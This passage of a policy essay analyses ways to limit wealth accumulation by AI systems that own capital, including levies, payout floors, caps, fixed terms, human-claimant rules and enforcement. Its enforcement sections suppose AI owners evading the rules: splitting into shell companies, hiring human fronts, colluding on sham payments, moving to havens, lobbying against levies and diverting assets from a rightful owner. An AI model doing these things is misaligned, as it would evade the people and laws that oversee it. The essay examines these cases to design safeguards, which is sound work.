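| Cap on holdings | Total wealth, or certain assets | Whoever receives the excess | No reason to earn more at the cap | The limit on foundations' stakes in companies |
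| Permits for chips and robots | The amount of hardware | The public | Fewer machines | Proposed for the AI industry |
| Fixed term | How long an AI can own something | The state or the public | A rush to spend near the end | Land leases and patents |
| Required human claimant | Wealth that belongs to nobody | The claimant | Probably little | Delaware's draft bill |

### A levy or a spending requirement

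Suppose again that AI owners reinvest 95% of their income and people reinvest 60%, and that people spend whatever the government collects. If AI owners pay a wealth levy at the rate w out of what they would have reinvested, their wealth grows at 0.95r − w, while people's grows at 0.6r. The two are equal when

w = 0.35 × r

To keep AI wealth from growing faster than people's, a levy would have to be 3.5% of assets a year at a 10% return and 35% at a 100% return. If returns rose to 100% and the levy stayed at 3.5%, AI wealth would still grow 31.5 percentage points a year faster than people's, so the government would have to raise the rate as returns rose.

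A payout floor set as a percentage of assets also fails when returns are high. If an AI owner must spend 5% of its assets each year, its wealth can grow by at most its rate of return minus 5 percentage points. At a 12.5% return, that limit is 7.5%, the same rate at which people's wealth grows. At higher returns, the AI owner's wealth can grow faster than people's. A floor of 40% of income would work at any return, because AI owners could then save no more than 60% of their income, the same share as people. Income would have to include gains on unsold assets.

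The table shows the growth gap in percentage points a year. The second column is also the levy that would close it.

| Return | No limit | 5% floor on assets | 5% floor, if people spend 3% of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.75 | −3 | −2 |
| 10% | 3.5 | −1 | −2 |
| 20% | 7 | 3 | −2 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 15 | −2 |
| 100% | 35 | 35 | −2 |

Trammell and Patel write that the rule requiring foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year will be "close to meaningless" under full automation unless Congress raises the floor, since returns will probably be many times higher. The third column supports this claim. At a 50% return, the floor delays the point when AI owners hold half of all wealth by only five years, from year 26 to year 31. At a 100% return, it has no effect, because an owner that spends 5% of its income is already spending 5% of its assets.

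But the last column shows that this depends on how people spend. If people spend 3% of their wealth each year whatever it earns, a floor of 3% of assets is enough to keep AI owners from pulling ahead at any return, and a 5% floor makes them fall behind. The estimate that people spend 3.2 cents a year from each extra dollar of stock fits either assumption. Trammell and Patel's remark therefore holds if very rich people would consume a large part of a very large income, but not if they would leave most of it invested.

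Trammell and Patel also suggest extending the spending requirement from foundations to individuals, so that heavy savers' wealth doesn't outgrow everyone else's. They have rich people in mind, but the rule would apply just as easily to AI systems that own capital. They admit that if the government confiscates whatever an owner fails to spend, the rule amounts to a "ham-fisted" 100% tax on saving above some level. They like that it is simple and doesn't have to be called a tax.

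A spending floor redirects money less effectively than a levy, because the owner chooses what to buy. Trammell and Patel expect some people to meet the requirement by "spending" on things close to investment, such as research. An AI owner could meet it by buying faster chips for itself or paying for simulations that benefit no person. If the law counted only gifts to people, the floor would work much like a levy, except that the AI would choose who got the money.

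### Taxing what an AI owner keeps

An ordinary tax on profits might collect very little from an AI that runs its own company. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) points out that the AI could reinvest most of its surplus and report hardly any taxable profit. American law lets a company deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year of purchase, so a company that earned $10 million and spent it all on servers could owe nothing that year, although it had become $10 million richer. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that a tax on such a company would have to cover everything it accumulates, not only its accounting profit.

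The United States already has an accumulated earnings tax, which takes 20% of the income that a company keeps beyond the reasonable needs of its business. Most companies can accumulate $250,000 before they have to justify it. But the tax applies only to companies that keep income to shelter their shareholders from the income tax on dividends, and an AI-run company without shareholders has nobody to shelter. Such a company could also argue that opening another shop was a reasonable need of the business, though it would have more trouble saying this about buying shares in unrelated companies.

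A version for AI owners would need to drop both conditions. At a 10% return, a 20% tax on everything they retained would delay the point at which they hold half of all wealth from year 131 to about year 287. As before, a rate of 37% would stop dilution at any return. The tax would take nothing in a year when the owner lost money, whereas a levy takes the same percentage every year.

### What if people save the money?

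The analysis so far assumes that people spend everything the government collects. If they save part of it, the levy adds to human wealth as well as slowing the growth of AI owners' wealth, and it adds more as AI owners get richer and pay more. Even a levy below the break-even rate then keeps the AI share from approaching 100%. The table shows where the share settles at a 10% return.

| Levy on AI assets | People spend all of it | People save 60% of it | People save all of it |
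|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Approaches 100% | 81% | 71% |
| 2% | Approaches 100% | 56% | 43% |
| 3% | Approaches 100% | 22% | 14% |
| 3.5% | Stays the same | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |

In the last column, people save the whole levy but still spend 40% of what it earns afterward. A public fund could save more. Suppose it received a 1% levy and, like the AI owners, reinvested 95% of its income. At a 10% return, AI owners that started with 1% of all wealth would see their share peak at about 15% after about 157 years, then shrink as the fund outgrew them. At a 50% return, their share would peak at about 62% after 42 years, so even with this fund, they would hold most wealth before a 1% levy began to reduce their share.

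Total wealth would grow almost as fast, because the fund would reinvest what the AI owners could not. But people would have less to spend, because at a 10% return the fund would pay out only 0.5% of its assets a year. If it paid out 3%, roughly the rule for Norway's oil fund, AI owners would end up with 60% of total wealth.

A government could also collect shares instead of cash. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for equity taxes that would make the public a part owner of companies that develop generative AI. If a company issued new shares to a public fund each year worth 1% of the total, the public would own about 39% of it after fifty years. If the company had no shareholders, the first such payment would also create a residual claimant, someone entitled to what is left after the company meets its other obligations.

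Universal basic capital, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* calls it, would give everyone a right to part of the income from capital. One version, by Garman, would make large firms transfer part of their market value to a fund that issued equal "supershares" to everyone. People would have to be barred from selling these rights or acquiring other people's, or ownership would concentrate again. The payments would grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas a fixed cash income would grow only if someone raised it. If the contributing firms included AI systems that own capital, the scheme would tax those systems and make people save the proceeds. If the fund instead bought shares on the open market, it would not slow their accumulation of wealth, but it would give people without savings a stake in the same growth.

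Korinek and Lockwood favor building up public holdings in AI companies early, as insurance. The holdings would become valuable if AI transforms the economy, just when wage taxes would bring in little, and would still earn a modest return if AI disappoints. Windfall clauses, which are voluntary promises by AI companies to share exceptional gains, serve a similar purpose. An AI owner could make the same promise, but there might be no one to hold it accountable for breaking it.

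Trammell and Patel discuss an extreme version in which the state owns all capital and shares the income equally. This would not require central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could still compete. They think the main reason to keep private owners in an automated economy would be to spread power. They also suggest that governments might need to set a maximum spending rate, so that people do not use up the assets that must support them and their heirs indefinitely.

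### Would workers end up paying?

Trammell and Patel's main proposal is a global and highly progressive tax on capital. They concede that people would save less, which would slow growth for as long as the tax lasts when growth comes from accumulating capital. They think the tax would still be worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality, because redistributing only income would leave ownership, and the power that goes with it, concentrated.

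The levy's cost looks small in the arithmetic above because all of the lost wealth would have belonged to AI owners. With a 10% return and no levy, total wealth would grow about 5,200-fold in the 131 years before AI owners held half of it. With the break-even levy, it would grow about 2,600-fold over the same period. People would be just as rich either way, and they could also spend the proceeds of the levy. This holds only if people's own income does not depend on how much capital AI owners build.

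If people still worked, a tax on capital would fall on workers, the economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). People save only if the return after tax makes up for waiting, which he puts at 3% to 5% a year. If a tax lowers the return below that, they spend instead of investing until capital is scarce enough to earn more again. Owners then get the same return after tax as before, but workers have fewer machines to work with and earn lower wages. If every country adopted the tax, capital could not avoid it by moving abroad, but people could still save less.

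Suppose savers require a 3% return after tax, wages are always 60% of income, and machines do not wear out. With a 40% tax on all capital income, capital has to earn 5% before tax. In the long run, the capital stock shrinks by 57% and wages fall by 29%. The lost wages equal about 17% of the economy's original income, while the tax raises only about 11%, so workers would be worse off even if they received all the revenue. Albrecht adds that the losses are larger if machines replace workers easily, because firms then cut back more on machines when capital becomes expensive. He sees a tension in Trammell and Patel's essay, because the conditions that let capital accumulate so quickly also let it shrink when a government taxes it.

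His argument has less force against a levy that only AI owners pay. In the earlier case, the AI owner has a discount rate of 1% and people have a rate of 3%. Without a levy, the AI owner keeps building until the return falls to 1%, and wages are high because machines are plentiful. With a 2% levy, the AI owner needs a return of 3%, as people do. Wages fall, but only to the level they would have reached without the AI owner, because people are willing to hold the capital themselves at 3%. A higher levy would not lower wages further in the long run.

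Under full automation there are no wages for the tax to fall on, and its remaining drawback is slower growth. Albrecht accepts that his objection is about the decades before full automation, though he doubts the economy will ever reach it. AI hardware goes out of date quickly. If it loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, new machines have to earn 33% a year no matter how many already exist. If the return drops below that, capital stops accumulating, and owners might receive 70% or 80% of all income instead of nearly 100%.

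### The tax that is best for people

The break-even levy would keep people's share of wealth from falling. A tax could instead aim to maximize what people consume over time, whatever their share. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the rate for an extreme case in which an AI entity owns all the capital and people live entirely on what the government collects from it. The entity spends part of its resources on its own goals and reinvests the rest. The spending on its own goals does nothing for people, and the government cannot tax it.

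Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more today leaves less to grow. It is Ramsey's question of how much a nation should save, except that here the nation saves by leaving capital with the AI. When γ = 1 for people, the best yearly tax equals people's discount rate, which they put at about 4%. This tax doesn't depend on the return on capital or the AI's goals.

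If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer (γ = 2) and capital grows by 20% a year before the tax, the best rate rises to about 11%. An AI that starts the year with $100 of capital would have $120 at the end, before tax. A 4% tax would give people $4.80 and leave $115.20 to grow, while a tax of about 11% would give them $12.70 and leave $107.30. The higher tax pays people more for about the first 14 years and less after that. People with γ = 2 choose the higher tax because they expect to be rich later in either case. If capital doubled every year, the same formula would give a rate of about 31%.

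In the earlier example, where people own capital too, the break-even tax at a 20% return is 7% of the capital that AI owners hold at the start of the year. People's share of wealth would keep shrinking under the 4% tax and would grow under the 11% tax. A society, particularly a patient one, could therefore choose the tax that was best for its own consumption and still see its share of wealth shrink.

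Korinek and Lockwood's AI entity does not react to the tax because it also has γ = 1, so it spends the same fraction of its resources at any tax rate. A real AI owner might spend more if the government took part of its savings. Korinek and Lockwood would tax an AI owner's profits from land or a monopoly at rates approaching 100%, because the owner needs no reward for supplying land that exists anyway. They would also apply the 4% result to charity. A nonprofit AI devoted to people's welfare would spend nothing on itself, give people about 4% of its assets each year and reinvest the rest. That percentage is close to the share of assets that American law requires foundations to distribute.

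Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is less worried that taxing capital would reduce investment. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, although standard theory advises against taxing the ordinary return on saving. He thinks they do so partly because these taxes make the economic system look legitimate, a benefit that he thinks may far outweigh the lost investment. In a very rich economy, some lost investment would matter even less. But he does not see why an AI that people no longer controlled would let them tax it.

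### Taxes that AI owners would hardly notice

A consumption tax is the usual recommendation for the period when wages decline but people still do the consuming. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth. A 25% sales tax, for example, is like taking 20% of each, because the government gets a fifth of whatever people have when they spend it. The tax does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later.

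But an AI owner can put off spending, and therefore paying a consumption tax, forever. Suppose it and a person each have $100 million that earns 10% a year. The person spends $4 million a year, including $800,000 in tax, and the AI owner spends $500,000, including $100,000 in tax. The AI owner still reinvests $9.5 million, as much as it would have without the tax. Trammell and Patel, discussing progressive consumption taxes, say that every dollar invested will eventually be consumed. That may be true of a family, but not necessarily of an AI that wants capital for its own sake. They do recognize that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would still eventually leave all capital in a few hands.

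A token tax is a tax on the output of AI models, which is measured in tokens, or pieces of words. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a September 2026 paper, finds that such a tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, because ownership of AI software is so concentrated. The effect then fades as income shifts from software to hardware. If AI services fell from 10% of all income to 0.1%, the revenue from a 20% tax on them would fall from 2% of income to 0.02%. A capital tax and universal basic capital both keep their effect because nearly all income eventually goes to capital.

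*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for the tax but does not really disagree. It limits its case to the first stage of the transition, while people still consume most of what the economy produces, because it considers the later stage likely only in the most extreme forecasts.

Taxes on computing hardware and robots fit AI owners better, since such owners would probably hold these assets. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly keep these taxes for the later stage, when they would tax the hardware that belongs to autonomous AI. Before then, a tax on every data center would discourage useful investment, most of it by people.

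Trammell and Patel also consider taxing land and other natural resources, because their supply doesn't shrink when taxed and nobody can move them abroad. But these resources earn only about 5% of world income. If AI owners held them in the same proportion as everyone else, a 100% tax on that income would take about 5% of the AI owners' earnings, a seventh of what is needed to stop dilution. Natural resources could earn a larger share if robots and solar panels eventually covered the planet and land became scarce.

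Trammell and Patel particularly like inheritance taxes. Much of what people leave behind is money they did not live long enough to spend, so taxing it should do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital. They would tax large inheritances and subsidize small ones. An AI owner that never dies would never pay the tax, just as medieval abbeys never paid kings the dues owed when a landholder died.

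### Caps and permits

A cap on the total wealth of AI owners would have no effect until they reached it. If the cap were 10% of all wealth and capital earned 10% a year, AI owners that started with 1% would reach it after 69 years. The government would then have to levy 3.5% of their assets every year to keep them at the cap. A separate cap on each owner would be easier to write into law, but it would limit the total only if the law counted an AI and its copies as a single owner. A progressive levy has the same problem, because a thousand small owners would pay less than one large owner with the same total wealth.

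An AI that has reached its wealth cap has no reason to earn more money unless it can spend it. This might be acceptable to people who argue that AIs should be allowed to earn and spend but not accumulate. But it could also lead a very capable AI to stop doing useful work.

The law could instead restrict which assets AI systems may own. A rule like the 20% cap on foundations' stakes in a company would leave people in control of companies without slowing the growth of AI systems' wealth much. A ban on owning land or power stations would make AI systems rent them from people, who may eventually have nothing else to sell. The ban would slow the growth of AI systems' wealth only if it lowered their returns.

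*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes "Plan A", a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which countries would agree on a maximum amount of computing hardware and robots and keep AI-run industry inside special economic zones. Companies would bid for permits to build and could trade them afterward. Everyone would receive a share of the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". The paper treats this as a tax on capital combined with a basic income, with the advantage that companies have to pay before they build anything. The plan would directly reduce growth more than most taxes do, because it deliberately limits how many machines exist. It would treat human and AI buyers alike, so AI owners could still gain a growing share of the permitted machines if they saved more.

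### Fixed terms

An AI's ownership rights could expire after a set number of years, with its assets passing to the public. Some property rights already expire this way. Much of the housing in Singapore stands on 99-year leases, after which the land returns to the state. A patent lasts about twenty years, and then anyone can use the invention.

Suppose people keep creating AI owners and give them 0.1% of human wealth every year. If the assets revert after 21 years, the limit one model law sets for most purpose trusts, AI owners would hold about 3% of all wealth at a 10% return. They would hold 12% with 50-year terms and 71% with 125-year terms, the period English law now allows most private trusts. At a 50% return, they would hold 18% even with 21-year terms, and 97% with 50-year terms. A term short enough to keep their share small when returns are high might therefore be too short for an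 AI owner to build anything that pays off slowly.

An owner also has a reason to spend its wealth before the term ends. An AI that cared about proving theorems, for example, might spend everything on computing in its last year. This would limit its wealth just as well, but the public would inherit very little. The law could prevent some of this by collecting a fraction of the assets every year instead, which would again be a levy.

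### A person behind every company

The simplest rule would be that some person must always be entitled to the profits. Delaware's draft bill takes this approach by requiring every Artificial Intelligence Company to have a member, but a stricter law would also have to ensure that the chain of ownership ends with a human being.

Requiring a person to own any company that an AI manages takes no money from anyone and probably does little to slow growth, because the AI can still run the company and reinvest its profits. The rule does not make the company save less, but the wealth belongs to a person who can withdraw it, pay tax on it and leave it to their children.

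How much redirecting AI-held wealth helps other people would depend on who can claim it. If the claimant is usually the founder, the same fortunes would accumulate among fewer people. If no founder or owner of an AI-run company can be found, the law could name a public fund as the claimant, much as estates without heirs already go to the state. The fund could then leave a well-run company alone and collect dividends from it, rather than sell it immediately at whatever price it would bring.

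## Would limits on AI wealth hold in practice?

Some AI wealth would escape almost any limit and keep growing at the full rate. At today's returns, a limit with a few gaps could hold for centuries, but if capital doubled every year, the same gaps could make it ineffective within a few decades. The limits most likely to last apply to every dollar of AI wealth, or to physical things like land and data centers. An AI can copy itself or change its legal address much more easily than anyone can hide a data center.

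### Splitting one owner into many

If each AI owner paid a yearly levy of 3.5% on its assets above $10 million, an owner with $1 billion would owe about $34.7 million. If it divided the money equally among 100 companies, it would owe nothing. The companies would cost it $100,000 a year at $1,000 each, the annual tax in the Delaware draft. To make splitting pointless, the government would have to raise that tax to about $350,000 per company, which would ruin an honest business the size of Andon Market.

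Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has modeled a similar problem with liability for accidents, as Solum reports in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners can spread one business over many entities with little capital each. Requiring a minimum amount of capital per entity therefore achieves little. For example, the victim of an accident can claim up to $100 million from a single company with that much capital. If the owners divide the same capital equally among a thousand companies, the victim can claim only $100,000 from the one that caused the accident. Zucca would add up the liability of all entities under common control. He would also make developers liable for defects in their models, because one defect can cause harm through every entity that uses the model.

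Adding up the assets of companies under common control would also make it harder to avoid a wealth cap or a progressive levy by splitting wealth among companies, but control is harder to establish for AIs than for people. Two copies of a model might work toward the same goal without any contract between them. Grouping companies by the model they use would be simpler, but it would treat ten thousand unrelated shops as if they had the same owner.

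A flat levy of 3.5% on every dollar avoids the problem, because an owner with $1 billion owes $35 million however many companies it sets up. The drawback is that small AI owners have to pay it too.

### A register of AI-run companies

In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a new kind of company, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It would work as follows:

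1. The owners disclose their identity to a national register. If they sell the company, the sale takes effect only when the register records it.
2. They give an AI manager a secret digital key, which lets it spend the company's money. The manager can give other AIs narrower permissions, such as making purchases of up to $100.
3. When one of these AIs deals with a bank, it presents a credential, and the bank checks it against the register in less than a second. The bank doesn't need to know who the owners are, but investigators can find out.
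4. The law eventually requires AIs to use an A-corp for any significant public business. A company that deals with an AI without checking its credential may share liability for the harm it does.

A-corps don't require anyone to decide how many AIs there are. Anyone with full use of an A-corp's key can spend everything it owns, so its manager has a strong reason to share the key only with AIs that have the same goals. If the manager chooses badly, the A-corp runs out of money. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect each surviving A-corp to behave like a single agent with its own assets, which a court can take away as punishment. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also suggests creating a legal "individual" that a court can punish. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate, so a government could presumably make an AI liable to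 fines while limiting how much it can save.

One AI could still run a thousand A-corps. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that each would cost money to register and fund, and that so many would be awkward to run. That might stop an AI from creating a company for every small task, but the expense and inconvenience would have to be very large to outweigh a tax saving of $34.7 million a year.

Requiring human owners would do more to limit AI wealth. Every A-corp would have a human residual claimant, so none would be an AI owner in the strict sense. The government could also add up each person's holdings across A-corps, and people cannot copy themselves to get around a limit. AIs might still get some use of the wealth, because owners could reward a good AI manager by letting it spend part of the company's money on its own goals.

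Arbel, Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that A-corps could become an oligarchy. They answer that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that such a tax might discourage work less than a tax on people does, since AIs may not value leisure. Voters could also let an A-corp grow only as it built a record of trustworthy behavior. These limits depend on the government being able to find the assets and still wanting to tax them.

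### Hidden owners

An AI that could not legally own a company might pay somebody to pose as the owner. Current ownership records would do little to prevent this. Delaware does not require a new LLC to name its owners, and *How to Count AIs* notes that companies created in the United States were exempt from the federal rule on reporting the people who own or control them.

Ending that exemption would help, but a person posing as the owner would just report himself as the owner. The law could instead treat him as the real owner and refuse to enforce any secret agreement with the AI, which would let him keep the money. Suppose he holds $10 million for the AI and would spend 3% of it a year if it were his. To keep him loyal, the AI would have to pay him roughly $300,000 a year, so the fortune would grow no faster than if he owned it. This works only if he can take the money. The AI could make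 that difficult by keeping the account passwords or by requiring several people to approve each payment.

A chain of companies in several countries can also hide an owner, because investigators have to request records from each country in turn. A government could shift the burden of proof to companies by treating a company as AI-owned, and charging it the levy, unless it names a human at the end of the chain.

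An AI could also transfer assets away from its rightful owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that tells its AI to generate profits. The AI sets up a new company and transfers some of the original company's patents to it, and the new company then sells medical software based on them. Courts sometimes hold a company liable for what its successor does, or disregard the legal separation between a company and the people behind it. They developed these rules to make someone pay for harm. To limit AI wealth, courts would also have to give the original company's owners a claim to the new company's profits.

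A court cannot seize cryptocurrency if only an AI knows the key, but it can punish people who do business with that AI. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that an unregistered AI would have trouble buying computing power, because sellers would prefer a customer they could sue. But a seller paid in advance would not need to sue, so the legal duty to check customers matters more than sellers' preferences.

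The government could stop dilution without finding every hidden account, because even AI owners that save heavily will hold a shrinking share of wealth if their return is low enough. Keeping hidden money out of land, listed shares and large data centers might lower its return enough.

### Saving disguised as spending

A payout floor gives AI owners a reason to describe their investments as spending. Suppose an AI owner with $100 million earns $10 million a year and must spend 40% of its income, but wants to spend only $500,000. It and an allied AI owner of the same size could each pay the other $3.5 million for "research". Both would meet the floor, and the payments would leave neither poorer. If the law counted the payments they received as income, they could still comply by raising the payments to about $5.8 million each.

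The law could ignore payments between AI owners, much as foundation law restricts grants from one foundation to another. But payments to people can be investments too. If an AI owner pays a human builder $3.5 million for a small data center, it still owns something worth about $3.5 million.

Measuring how much the owner's wealth has grown is more reliable than checking its invoices. If it starts the year with $100 million and ends with $109.5 million, it has saved $9.5 million. But assets with no market price are hard to value. The owner might spend $3.5 million on research and produce a secret invention worth $20 million, which its accounts would not show. The tax authority would eventually see the income from the invention, so hiding it would mostly delay the tax. At high returns, even a few years' delay would be valuable unless the government charged interest at a similar rate.

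Fixed terms have a similar weakness, because an AI whose property rights were about to expire could sell everything cheaply to a new AI with a full term ahead of it. To prevent this, the law would have to attach the expiry date to the assets, so that a buyer got only the remaining years.

### Moving to a friendlier place

A company can change its legal home without moving any machines. *How to Count AIs* cites *Bank of Augusta v. Earle*, an 1839 Supreme Court case, for the rule that a company from one state may make contracts in another if no law there prohibits it. So one permissive state could charter AI-owned companies that operate across the country, though a stricter state could probably set conditions on them and tax what they own within its borders.

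Argentina is openly competing for companies run by AI. A government representative said its bill aims to attract them, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. Arbel thinks a welcoming law could give the country a "huge competitive advantage", while the investor Lan Xuezhao expects the law to achieve little by itself, because businesses will follow talented people. Despite this competition, the bill would still require a human administrator, CNA reports. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) says the government decided to revise the part on automated companies after criticism. In late September 2026 the plan was still a bill, and technology analysts were calling it a leap into the void, according to Culshaw's *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* (2026).

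Machines are harder to move, but their owner can build the next ones somewhere else. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment into the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At a 100% return, this takes at most a year.

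Capital can move this fast even at low returns if it wears out quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year. Suppose the investor has $100 million of chips in each country and earns 5% after replacing what wears out. If all the replacements and new investment go to the low-tax country, then after one year that country has $140 million of chips and the other $70 million.

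Trammell and Patel add that factories without workers could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or outer space, where no country has jurisdiction. But a data center at sea would still need chips from factories on land and customers who could pay for its services, so governments could tax what it bought and sold. Governments would lose this power if machines at sea or in space could supply all their own needs.

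Governments can also put pressure on tax havens. In 2010, the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments from America to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Such a tax is withheld at source, meaning that whoever sends the money deducts the tax before it leaves. Withholding would work against AI owners in a haven as long as they earned much of their income from countries that withheld tax this way.

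Trammell and Patel point out that tax havens are easy to punish today because their economies are small. Under full automation, a haven might attract so much capital that its economy became larger than the rest of the world's combined. It could then ignore sanctions or threaten the countries that imposed them. So a treaty would be much easier to enforce if countries signed it before any haven grew that large. Trammell and Patel have some hope that AI could help by detecting cheating sooner and making threats of punishment more believable. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think that large countries could start on their own, because others would want access to their markets.

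### Changing the law

AI owners might find it cheaper to get rid of a levy than to evade it. If they held $1 trillion, a 3.5% levy would cost them $35 billion a year, so they would gain from getting it suspended for a year if the lobbying cost less than that. If the government shared the $35 billion equally among 340 million Americans, each would get about $100, so most people would have little reason to follow the debate.

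A ban on political spending by AI owners would help, but their landlords, suppliers and lawyers could still lobby for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that legal personhood could let AIs act independently in politics as well as finance, according to tportal's *Tvrtke bez direktora, zaposlenika i vlasnika?*. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argues that personhood would let governments tax, supervise and shut down AI-run companies. He may be right about a small company. But if AI owners paid 30% of a government's revenue, the government would have to cut almost a third of its spending or find the money elsewhere if it shut them down.

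A government could reduce its dependence on the levy by saving the revenue in a public fund instead of spending it. It could also write the limit on AI wealth so that lawmakers would not have to keep renewing it. AI owners could defeat a fixed levy on assets just by blocking increases as returns rose, but they would need to win a vote to weaken a tax set at a fixed percentage of retained income.

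Trammell and Patel are more optimistic about voters. They expect redistribution to get easier in some respects as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. People also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages, and would probably see a nonhuman owner's income as even less deserved.

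### Which limits survive partial enforcement?

In the earlier example, AI owners start with 1% of all wealth and reinvest 95% of their income. Suppose the government adds a break-even levy, but some AI owners never pay it. The table shows how long those owners would take to hold half of all wealth.

| AI wealth that the levy covers | 5% return | 10% return | 100% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 263 years | 131 years | 13 years |
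| 90% | 395 years | 197 years | 20 years |
| 99% | 526 years | 263 years | 26 years |

A levy covering 90% of AI wealth would cause a delay of 66 years at a 10% return, but less than seven years at a 100% return. The real delay would probably be shorter, because AI owners who paid the levy would see others escaping it and try to do the same.

Enforcement works much better if nobody can count on escaping every year. Suppose all AI owners hide their wealth, and inspectors find a random one in 20 each year and take 70% of what it has. As a group, AI owners would lose about 3.5% of their wealth a year, enough to stop dilution at a 10% return. At a 50% return, inspectors would have to take five times as much each year.

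A government could also tax all capital and refund the tax to people, instead of searching for AI systems that own capital. It would collect the tax on data centers, land and companies, whoever owned them. Each person could claim back the tax on up to, say, $1 million of capital. An AI system with $1 billion would need a thousand people to make false claims for it to avoid the tax entirely. Splitting itself into more companies would not help, because the refund would depend on the number of people. Rich people would pay the tax on everything above $1 million, which fits Trammell and Patel's proposal for a progressive tax on capital.

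A rule that every company must have a human claimant, someone with a legal right to its profits, has an advantage over a tax because claimants have their own reason to enforce it. They could become rich by finding a hidden fortune, while a tax inspector would gain little personally. The rule would fail for companies whose claimant was missing, frightened or content with a small payment, and those companies' wealth would keep compounding.
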